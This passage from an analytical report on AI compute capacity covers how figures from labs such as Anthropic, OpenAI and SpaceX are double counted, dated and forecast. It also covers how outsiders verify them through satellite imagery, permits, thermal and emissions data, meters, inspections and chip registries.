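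The terms have changed twice since then. SpaceX's June prospectus added a three-month period before anyone could give notice. Anthropic's October prospectus describes a much larger deal with a later exit (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

| Disclosure | Monthly payment at full capacity | Maximum total | First date for giving 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May 2026 | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | Any time |
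| SpaceX, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | $120.5 billion | January and March 2027, for different agreements |

Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) estimates that the agreements could end as early as around late April and late June 2027. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December 2026. From then until those dates, it would pay less than $22 billion, under a fifth of the maximum. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft in this way, and it must pay them even for capacity it leaves idle. A single total for Anthropic's reserved capacity would mix these two kinds of contract.

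SpaceX relied on the notice period when staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether it should have published the contracts. Its lawyers replied that SpaceX did not substantially depend on them, because either side could leave and SpaceX could easily move the chips to other customers or use them for its own models. Ending the deal would therefore leave SpaceX's owned capacity unchanged but remove a large part of the capacity available to Anthropic.

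The contracts also reduce what SpaceX has for its own AI division, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the group estimates each developer's computing capacity, puts SpaceX's fleet at about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. It subtracts Colossus 1 to reach an estimate of about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. That is probably too high, because SpaceX promised Anthropic about 325,000 chips across both sites, according to its June prospectus, which is about 95,000 more than Colossus 1 holds. If those are recent Nvidia chips worth about 2.5 H100e each, SpaceXAI had closer to 900,000 H100e. Google was due to start renting another 110,000 chips in October, and the start-up Reflection AI has a smaller deal.

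### Models sold through another company's cloud

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own clouds, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. The chips that process those customers' requests could count as the developer's capacity or the cloud company's. The choice changes Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25 per cent.

Epoch AI uses each developer's accounts to decide which chips to count. Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales and pays for the computing, so Epoch AI includes the chips. Until 2026 OpenAI booked only its 20 per cent share of Microsoft's sales and paid for none of the computing, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out. Since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of these sales.

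The excluded chips may amount to as much as 25 per cent of OpenAI's own fleet. For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts with the $360 million that the company reportedly passed to its cloud partners in 2025. If the partners kept 20 to 40 per cent of each sale, their sales of Claude were between $900 million and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI assumes roughly $1 billion and concludes that these sales used about 10 per cent of Anthropic's computing, because most of the rest went to research and training. If sales were $1.8 billion, the share would be nearly twice as large.

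Following the companies' accounts is convenient because reports of Anthropic's spending probably already include this computing. But two identical servers in a partner's data centre then count differently depending on whose model they run. If Anthropic adopted OpenAI's accounting method, its estimated capacity would fall by about a tenth with no change in hardware.

Control of the chips is a better test for a regulator. A developer may be unable to switch a partner's chips from serving customers to training a new model, so those chips add little to the developer's training capacity. An investor may still want to include them, because Anthropic earns money from them. Developers could satisfy both by reporting this capacity on a separate line, and Epoch AI may add such a category if Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models grows large enough.

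### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts against Anthropic's 1.4

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI sent investors a memo arguing that it was pulling ahead of Anthropic in computing capacity. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, the memo put 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI and 1.4 for Anthropic. OpenAI planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and expected Anthropic to have 7 or 8 by the end of 2027.

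| Question | OpenAI's 1.9 GW | Anthropic's 1.4 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the figure? | OpenAI | OpenAI, about a competitor |
| IT power or facility power? | Probably IT power | Unknown |
| Does it include models sold through other clouds? | Probably not | Unknown |
| Which chips? | Mostly Nvidia | Amazon, Google and Nvidia |

The third question could change the size of OpenAI's lead. Anthropic's stated capacity was 74 per cent of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts included partners' clouds and OpenAI's figure did not, removing them would reduce Anthropic's figure to about 1.26 gigawatts, or 66 per cent of OpenAI's. Adding them to OpenAI's figure instead could raise it by up to 25 per cent, to about 2.4 gigawatts, and Anthropic's figure would then be 59 per cent of OpenAI's.

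The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI looks wider when measured by spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 per cent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived too late in the year to add much to the annual bill. Amazon's and Google's chips may also have cost it less than Nvidia's cost OpenAI, and the two companies could account for their spending differently. The public figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

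Other evidence suggests that 1.4 gigawatts is at least plausible. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of 871 watts of IT power per chip, those alone would need almost 0.9 gigawatts, and Anthropic also rents chips from Google and others. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e (range 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic had 1.19 million (range 0.84 to 1.72 million). Although the ranges overlap, Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more, partly because it had raised more money.

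The memo's claim about the future is weaker. OpenAI told investors that its growth was "materially ahead and widening", but its own target is for 2030, while its estimate for Anthropic is for the end of 2027. If OpenAI grew at a constant rate from 1.9 gigawatts to 30 by the end of 2030, it would have about 5.7 gigawatts at the end of 2027, less than the 7 or 8 it expected Anthropic to have. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, OpenAI would have about 7.5, roughly level with Anthropic. OpenAI may plan to grow fastest in the early years, but it could have shown this directly by giving a target for the end of 2027.

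A comparison of the two companies would need figures for the same day, in operational IT power, with partners' clouds on a separate line. The figures would also have to distinguish capacity that either company could soon lose, which matters more for 2026 than for 2025 because of Anthropic's SpaceX contracts.

### Reporting rules that remove the overlap

Companies could prevent most double counting by following three rules:

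- Report owned, leased and reserved capacity and options on separate lines, and state whether each line refers to buildings or chips.
- State how much of each line another company can also report, and that company's role.
- Give the notice period and the earliest date on which either party could end the contract.

The third rule needs both parts because "90 days' notice" did not fully describe the SpaceX deal by October. At that point, neither side could give notice until January.

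In the next table, a landlord owns the example campus's two operational buildings and rents them to a cloud company. The cloud company owns the chips. It reserves 150 megawatts of capacity for an AI developer and uses the rest itself.

| Company | Capacity it holds (MW) | Passed on to another company (MW) | Kept for its own use (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Cloud company | 200 | 150 | 50 |
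| AI developer | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| **Total** | **550** | **350** | **200** |

Without the middle column, a sector total would come to 550 megawatts, almost three times the actual capacity. Options make the error worse. If the AI developer also had an option on the other eight buildings and announced "up to 950 megawatts", the total would reach 1,350 megawatts, with only 200 running.

According to Epoch AI's records, cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so adding the two developers' capacity to the owners' totals for the end of 2025 would count roughly 2.9 million H100e twice.

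The second rule exposes some commercial information. A cloud company with one large customer would reveal that customer's capacity by reporting how much it passes on. Describing the customer only as "an AI developer" would hide its name, though rivals might guess it. A cloud company with several customers could publish their combined capacity and give the individual names and amounts to a regulator in confidence. Analysts could still use the combined figure to remove the overlap.

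## Reference dates and forecast dates

Two figures with the same stage, unit and kind of claim may still not be comparable if they describe different days. A capacity report can involve four dates, but news stories often give only one and don't specify which.

Suppose the owner of the example campus issues a second report, for 31 December 2026. Since September, technicians have filled and tested the half-empty building, and nothing else has changed.

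| Date | Meaning | Example campus |
|---|---|---|
| Reference date | The day on which the figure was true | 31 December 2026 |
| Publication date | The day the owner released the figure | 1 March 2027 |
| Stage date | The day a building reached its current stage | 20 November 2026, when the third building became operational |
| Forecast date | When the owner expects a building to reach a later stage | July 2027 to March 2028, for the fourth building to become operational |

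Companies can confuse the date they contract capacity with the date it starts running, even when they give a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI said it had reached its 2029 goal several years early, with 3 of the 10 gigawatts contracted in the previous 90 days. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts for 2025, so most of the 10 cannot have been running. It met the goal by signing contracts, which give little indication of when the capacity will be running.

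### Growth between two reports

The campus's growth from September to December depends on what the owner counts.

| Measure | 30 September | 31 December | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational IT power | 200 MW | 300 MW | 50% |
| Chips installed | 144,000 | 172,000 | 20% |
| IT power of all buildings with power | 300 MW | 300 MW | 0% |

All three figures are correct. The 50 per cent figure is the least informative about hardware, because half the building's chips were already in place in September and only changed category when the rest arrived.

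Converting the 50 per cent increase to a yearly rate is even more misleading. Growth of 50 per cent in 92 days is fivefold growth in a year, which would give the campus 1,500 megawatts by the end of 2027, although its ten buildings can hold only 1,000. If the September report came out on 2 November, an analyst using publication dates would count 119 days between the reports and get 3.5-fold yearly growth. Both rates come from the opening of one building, which a stage date for each building would show.

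The phrase "fourth-quarter capacity" is ambiguous too. The campus had 200 operational megawatts for the first 50 days of the quarter and 300 for the other 42, so it averaged 246 megawatts and ended the quarter with 300.

### What "1.9 GW for 2025" could mean

OpenAI's capacity figures have the same ambiguity. Its finance chief set out the company's growth in January 2026 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* lists her figures as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and approximately 1.9 in 2025, but doesn't specify whether they are averages or year-end values. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* treats them as year-end values. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* describes the 1.9 gigawatts as a projection.

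Whether a figure is a year-end value or an annual average matters a great deal when capacity triples every year. If OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and grew at a steady rate in between, its average for 2025 was about 1.1 gigawatts. If 0.6 and 1.9 were instead the averages for 2024 and 2025, the same growth rate puts the company at about 3.2 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

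OpenAI's spending suggests that 1.9 gigawatts was its capacity at the end of 2025, not its average for the year. Its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 comes to about $14 billion per gigawatt if it used 1.1 gigawatts on average, and less than $9 billion if it used 1.9. Epoch AI puts the cost of building and equipping a gigawatt at $38 billion, so a cloud company charging the lower price would need more than four years to recover its costs, before paying for electricity. That is possible if Microsoft gave OpenAI very good terms, but the higher price is more plausible. OpenAI could have made this clear by adding "at year end" to the figure.

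Relative dates cause a similar problem. In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI said it expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year (Quartz, 2026). A reader who sees that forecast in a later article that omits the memo's date will put the deadline months too late.

### Errors in recorded dates

Outsiders who compile databases seldom know the day a site started running. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and 2025. They usually recorded the date of the first public report that a system existed as its "first operational" date. They expected most of these dates to be a few weeks to a few months late, because owners sometimes wait before announcing a system. Other owners announce a system before anyone can use it, so a date can also be too early.

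A delay of this kind distorts a snapshot more than a trend. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. If every date were three months late, the leading system on any given day would look about a fifth too small, but the measured growth rate would stay the same because the whole curve would shift by the same amount. The measured rate would change only if the delay changed. If owners had announced systems three months late in 2019 and immediately in 2025, the true rate of 2.5 would appear as about 2.6.

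Epoch AI now maintains that dataset and deliberately dates each system from the first confirmation that it was running. It counts a system as operational once a customer could run a job on at least 80 per cent of it, which for a building on the example campus means about 46,000 of its 57,500 chips. The definition used here requires all of them, so the two tests can give different stage dates for the same building even if both observers have perfect information.

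For its newer database of large sites, Epoch AI estimates first operation from construction progress, assuming it comes 150 days after the roof is finished. If cooling and power equipment are not in place by then, it waits for evidence of them. The estimate can be too early or too late because some crews fit out buildings faster than others. Epoch AI also uses company disclosures, but some companies count a site as "operational" from the day it first drew power to run, and others from the day its computers came online.

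Estimates based on chip sales depend instead on the assumed lag between sale and use. In June 2026, Epoch AI assumed a lag of one quarter to estimate how much of the world's AI computing capacity its database covered. It divided the 5.2 million H100e operating at the sites in its database on 31 March by the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, which gives 26 per cent. A longer lag would mean fewer chips in service. With a lag of about five months, the better divisor would be the roughly 15 million H100e that Epoch AI counted as delivered by early November 2025, and the share would be 35 per cent. Chip makers' reporting periods also do not always line up, and Epoch AI had to extrapolate part of its sales total for the last quarter of 2025.

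### Rules for forecasts

A forecast should be a range of dates with a probability attached. In its June data, Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 as reaching 1.1 million H100e on 1 July 2026, but it expects its dates for record-setting sites to be within three months of the actual date only 80 per cent of the time, and allows six months for other sites. It dates the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus to "January 2028" in one article and to 1 January 2028 in a data table, probably because the table requires a day.

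Epoch AI also considers delays more likely than early openings, so the range should extend further after the most likely date than before it. The forecast must specify the project stage too. The owner of the example campus might give an 80% chance that the fourth building will be operational between July 2027 and March 2028, with October 2027 the most likely month.

Owners and analysts should also keep every earlier forecast, with the date they made it. Databases that overwrite an old date with a new one make delayed projects look on schedule. Epoch AI's articles from November 2025 and June 2026 are both still public, so anyone can compare them.

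| Milestone | November 2025 forecast | June 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase operational | March 2026 | By 16 April 2026 |
| Colossus 2 reaches 1 GW of facility power | February 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene reaches 1 GW of facility power | July 2026 | 1 November 2026 |

The June data are in H100e, so the last two rows depend on a conversion. In March 2026, Abilene had 288 megawatts of facility power for about 250,000 H100e. At that ratio, a gigawatt corresponds to roughly 870,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had 560,000 in April, so its chips would need about 50% more power per H100e than Abilene's for the February forecast to have been right. The July and November dates were still forecasts in June. By these figures, Colossus 2 slipped about five months and Abilene about four, while Fairwater was close to schedule. The Fairwater date is the least reliable of the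 three, since Microsoft was still doing start-up work there that spring.

Checking a forecast against its saved list of projects can reveal errors that comparing totals would miss. SynMax, which sells construction forecasts based on satellite images, checked the 168 projects, totaling 11 gigawatts, that the data firm IIR Energy expected to open between 8 September 2025 and 30 June 2026. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* reports that about 10 gigawatts opened across the market by the deadline, close to the forecast total. But only 5.5 gigawatts of the original list opened on time, and most of the other capacity that opened came from projects added to the database later.

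SynMax presents the exercise as proof of its method, which it partly is. Where a developer's date fell before the earliest date SynMax thought possible, 99 per cent of the capacity missed the developer's date. The published results do not show how often buildings were finished between SynMax's own earliest and latest dates, which buyers of its forecasts would most want to know.

The record should name the forecaster. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver the Stargate campus in New Mexico in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected first power in 2029. A single "expected" column would omit one of these dates. A sequence of forecasts is more useful than the latest one alone, as the Nebius site in New Jersey shows. In March 2025 its developer expected to deliver 25 megawatts by July and 50 by September. In June it moved the first delivery to August, and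 in September it described the 50-megawatt building as about to be handed over. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building was complete in January or February 2026. Each forecast was off by only a few months, but a lender who saw all three would have added some months to the next.

### Restating old figures

When an owner changes a definition, it should recalculate its earlier figures under the new one. Suppose technicians had not finished the example campus's third building by December, but the owner had begun to count every building with power as operational. The reported figure would still rise from 200 to 300 megawatts. Restating September's figure as 300 megawatts would show that no new building had opened.

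In November 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. It now uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The change of unit accounts for almost all of this 14 per cent fall. At Epoch AI's usual overhead, a gigawatt of server power corresponds to 1.14 gigawatts of IT power, so the earlier estimate is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

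### How long a figure should stand

Reports of computing capacity could adopt date and expiry fields from emissions accounting. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) proposes a framework for companies that buy AI services, in which model providers are asked to state a "reference period" for their energy data, a "valid until" date and a methodology version. In its example, data for the first quarter of 2026 expire in the third quarter. The framework does not cover computing capacity, so applying these fields to capacity is this report's own proposal.

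Energy per unit of work is an average over a period, but capacity exists on a particular day, so a capacity figure needs a reference date. Quarter-ends are convenient because companies already close their accounts then. China's official survey goes further and sets one moment for every operator. The framework makes the methodology version optional on the grounds that fast growth in AI use could outweigh the effect of a change in method. For capacity, the version should be compulsory, because switching from IT power to facility power adds 30 per cent to a figure, about as much as the record for a single site grows in one quarter.

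Two quarters is a sensible limit on the age of a capacity figure for one campus, because the capacity changes only when a building opens or closes. The example campus's December figure could stand until 30 June 2027, just before the earliest date for the fourth building. If a building opened sooner, the owner would update the figure then.

Figures for the largest site in the world go out of date faster. Epoch AI estimates that the record capacity in H100e has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, so a six-month-old figure would be about 45 per cent too low. In IT power, where the record doubles every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, it would be about a third too low. Three months is a better age limit for figures used in rankings and national totals. Expired figures should be kept with their reference dates, because they are needed to calculate later growth rates.

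### Retired chips

A total based on chips sold keeps rising even after owners switch the oldest ones off. The emissions framework assumes that AI hardware lasts four years at the largest cloud companies and six at providers for which it has no information. If the computing power sold triples each year, chips more than four years old make up about 1 per cent of all the computing power sold to date, and an analyst can ignore them. If sales growth slowed to 30 per cent a year and stayed there, their share would eventually reach 35 per cent.

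Retiring chips immediately lowers a single site's operational capacity. If the owner of the example campus replaced all the chips in one building, capacity would fall from 300 to 200 megawatts until the new chips passed their tests. Pilz and colleagues keep an old system in their totals until its successor starts operating, then remove it. This method avoids counting both and works well when an owner adds chips to a running system, but during a full replacement it would give 300 megawatts throughout.

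Owners should record the day they take chips out of service as a stage date. This prevents double counting when they sell the chips, because the buyer may be running them in another building while the seller's last published figure still includes them.

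## Checking capacity from satellite images and public records

A data centre's owner can state the stage, unit and date of a capacity figure and still get the figure wrong. Outsiders can check the figure for a large data centre because these sites produce so much heat that most need outdoor cooling equipment. Analysts count that equipment in satellite images and compare the result with permits, company statements and drone footage.

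### Finding a site and dating its buildings

The first clue to a data centre's location is usually a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, and it may name only a county. Epoch AI's researchers then search the area in Google Earth and in free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land there and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. If the images show nothing useful, a permit often gives a more exact address.

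A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators along the walls, and a substation nearby. A similar building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These signs vary by country. For example, substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors.

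Sentinel-2 images are frequent enough to date land clearing and roof construction, but their ten-metre pixels are too coarse to show fans. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so analysts buy few of them.

Dated satellite images can be used to check a company's account of its progress. The developer Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and an image from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the "steel structures" were complete. However, an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel appears to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Comparing images from successive months also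 shows when work has stopped, as Cleanview found at Project Matador.

### Counting fans

Epoch AI's cooling model estimates how much heat a site's cooling equipment can remove. Its researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity closely follows the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. They then convert cooling capacity to IT power:

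IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is a little above 1, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

Suppose an analyst counts 55 chillers at one building of the example campus, the model gives 2 megawatts for each, and the cooling overhead is 1.1. The estimated IT power is 55 × 2 ÷ 1.1, or 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time, which gives a range of 71 to 140 megawatts. Counting chillers at all ten buildings would not narrow the range much, because identical chillers would produce the same error each time.

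Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it compared the model's predictions with reference values such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were 77 to 118 per cent of those values. That range probably understates the error at new sites, because Epoch AI had already adjusted the model using the same reference data. The factor of 1.4 is a better guide for those sites. Product specifications suggest that capacity could be twice or half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though Epoch AI has not found errors that large.

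Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provided one of the closest matches. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a building there, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' nominal water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts. However, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building. Spare towers might explain the difference. The check supports estimating cooling capacity from fans, but not estimating IT power from cooling capacity.

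Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Based on company disclosures, filings and other evidence, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter of the original estimate.

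Cooling towers that evaporate water can look from above like equipment that blows air over hot pipes, but they remove far more heat. Omaha's towers remove about 15 megawatts of heat per fan. Fairwater has 172 slightly larger fans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. If they all serve the first building, each supports only about 2 megawatts of computers. The researchers noticed the mistake because the result was absurd, but a similar mistake at a larger building might have looked plausible.

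The model did well when tested against a disputed claim. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster, as Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* reported. Epoch AI published an image that showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. SpaceX's share prospectus later described the site's first two clusters as having 210 and 220 megawatts of "compute power", which together fall far short of a gigawatt even with overheads added. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records only the first of the two as running that January, so the site had more cooling than its chips needed.

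### Permits for generators and turbines

Air permits provide a separate estimate of power. The permit for a site's diesel generators lists their number and capacity, and owners often install enough to run the whole data centre during a power cut. For one building of the example campus, the permit might list 52 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, which would imply 130 megawatts of facility power. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup power than they need to run the whole site.

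Permit applications for gas turbines often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name, though the name may be unfamiliar. For example, Mississippi's regulator issued the permit for Colossus 2's gas plant to MZX Tech LLC.

Comparing permits with images can show whether a company has installed more equipment than regulators allowed. At Colossus 1, in Memphis, aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15 temporary ones. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Officials approved 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12 on the site.

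A permit can be checked against a satellite image only if both cover the same machines. Cleanview estimated that 59 turbines with about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity were visible at Colossus 2's plant in mid-May 2026. Regulators had approved 41 permanent turbines in March, but the company had not installed any of them, and the 59 were separate temporary units. By August the state's records listed 1,771 megawatts of turbines at the plant, nearly twice the 946 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI gave for the data centre. A turbine count therefore gives only an upper limit on power.

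### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI has six estimates of the facility power of each building at Stargate Abilene, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. For all eight buildings, the lowest estimate gives 1.1 gigawatts and the highest 1.5. The chosen value gives just under 1.2, which matches the developer's description of the campus.

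Oracle has since supported the estimate. In September 2026 it said the six buildings it had delivered totaled 618 megawatts, or 103 megawatts of IT power each, the same figure that the developer, Crusoe, had reported. At a peak PUE of 1.4, each building's facility power is about 144 megawatts. Oracle and Crusoe work on the same project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a meter reading.

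Epoch AI made a larger error about how many buildings were running. Its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, counted four buildings and 0.6 gigawatts as operational. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which is the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now estimates that the third and fourth buildings started on 23 May. The April report was about right on power per building, but its total was twice what was running.

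The current total of 824 megawatts also includes two buildings whose start date is a guess. Epoch AI noted that the eighth building looked much the same in March 2026 as the third had in September 2025. It assumed that the third had taken seven months from that point, and so dated the last two buildings to 1 November. But Epoch AI now records the third building as taking about eight months, which would move the date to late November. Oracle has not given a date for either building.

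### Signs that a building is running

Satellite images show construction better than operation. A finished building changes little on the outside, so analysts look for smaller signs that it is running. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans. Spinning fans look smeared because a satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also uses water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside as evidence.

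Thermal cameras on drones can detect heat from a data centre. SynMax, which sells construction forecasts, flew one over Abilene and found warm heat exchangers across the top section of the first building. Heat doesn't prove that a site is operational, because chips also produce heat while engineers test them, so a warm building could be energised or operational. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* therefore goes too far in calling thermal imaging the "definitive method" for confirming this. A cold building might also have power but no workload running.

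SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that the first 50-megawatt building at Nebius' site in Vineland, New Jersey, showed no sign of heat from running equipment on 9 March 2026. An industry database had listed the building as operational from October 2025, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that about 25 megawatts were running there in mid-December. Either one of these accounts is wrong or the chips were off when the drone flew over. Repeated flights would help to settle it.

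Thermal satellites could do the same where drones cannot fly. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre-resolution heat image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas. The company launched a second satellite in March 2026.

Satellites can also detect gas turbines by their pollution. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied Colossus 2's gas plant using NASA's TEMPO instrument, which measures air pollution over the United States every hour. They rotated the images to align the wind direction, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the pollution from before the plant opened. Tests at seven power plants with smokestack monitors showed that the method underestimated emissions by a factor of 1.78, which they corrected for.

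The plume first appeared in December 2025 and grew until August 2026. From March on, emissions averaged about 870 kilograms an hour, 19 times the level expected under the permit for the permanent turbines. Emissions rose more slowly than turbine capacity, which suggests the company was running only some of the turbines. The method would not have detected a plant that met the permit's limits. Epoch AI estimates that the site's first chips were running in October, two months before the plume appeared, so the lack of a plume does not show that a site is idle.

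### What outside estimates miss

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. When the database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites and about 15 per cent of that capacity. It now has 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If it covers the same share of power as of computing capacity, the interval implies a world total of 20 to 52 gigawatts.

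Part of the missing capacity is at sites below 100 megawatts, which are numerous and attract less news coverage. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which reviews ways to detect hidden AI hardware, estimates that a site with 10,000 H100 equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat and needs unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. Newer chips make detection harder, since the example campus's chips would need only about 7 megawatts of IT power to provide 10,000 H100 equivalents.

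Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, where many local governments publish permits online. Elsewhere, analysts often lack such documents, so they learn little about a project until builders clear the land. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make the database more balanced.

Some large buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centres, are also hard to measure because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. One of these data centres can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. When cooling equipment isn't visible, analysts can use floor area. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses machine learning to predict missing power capacities from a building's size and local climate. A model trained mostly on ordinary data centres would probably underestimate the power capacity of AI buildings, because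 their racks draw far more power.

Satellite images rarely show who uses a site, and they cannot show which chips are inside or how full the racks are. For Horinger, Epoch AI multiplied chip capacity by 76 per cent, the reported rack occupancy for the surrounding development zone, which may differ from the occupancy of Huawei's own buildings. The assumed chip type can change an estimate even more. Epoch AI lists Google's first and third Omaha buildings at 79 megawatts each but estimates their capacity at 40,000 and 111,000 H100 equivalents, because it assumes that the third has newer chips.

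Commercial trackers cover more sites. SemiAnalysis says its *Datacenter Industry Model* follows more than 5,000 facilities and adds property records and power data obtained through public records requests. It also compares its totals with chip shipments, which can reveal missing sites. But the model is sold to institutions, so the public cannot check its estimates as they can Epoch AI's published calculations.

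### Other ways to check a company's report

Regulators, lenders and customers can ask for evidence that outsiders don't have. The table compares what each kind of check would show at the example campus on 30 September 2026.

| Check | What it would find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Three finished buildings, about 300 MW of IT power (range 214 to 420) | A half-filled building looks full |
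| Utility meter | A peak of up to 325 MW of facility power | On-site power may not appear |
| Inspection | 144,000 chips installed, 115,000 of them in finished buildings | Needs access to the site |
| Auditor sign-off | 200 MW operational, with the owner and tenant | Depends on company records |
| Chip registry | 144,000 chips registered at the campus | Does not show whether chips work |

Utilities already have meter data, and a company would find it difficult to exaggerate its peak load. The Memphis utility has published the power it supplies to Colossus 1. A utility's meter would record almost none of Colossus 2's power use, though, because the site runs on its own turbines. A regulator would need turbine readings for such sites.

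Inspectors can count chips and see whether engineers have finished testing them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that governments could start inspections immediately, while most of the technical alternatives need years of development. Inspectors could check a random sample of racks. One building at the example campus has about 800 racks of 72 chips. If 40 racks were empty, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. Companies may object to inspectors seeing how they arrange their equipment.

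An auditor could check a company's figure against test records, invoices and contracts without publishing them. Auditors would therefore be the best check on double counting, since leases and cloud contracts show which company uses each megawatt. They would need fixed definitions of terms such as "operational", and some auditors would need engineers to judge the test records.

A chip registry would track chips from the factory to the data centre, though smuggled chips could escape it. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers may be able to train one model across many sites. Future chips could confirm their rough location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. This would only work if nobody could extract a chip's private key and use it to fake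 the chip's location.

Regulators could use cheaper checks, such as satellite images and meter readings, to decide where to send inspectors. Suppose the owner of the example campus reported 300 megawatts operational instead of 200. Satellite images would support the claim, because three buildings look finished. But the utility's meter would never have gone above 325 megawatts, although 300 megawatts of IT power could draw 390. The shortfall could be due to idle or missing chips, and an inspector could find out which by visiting the third building.

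## Reporting accelerator counts in broad classes

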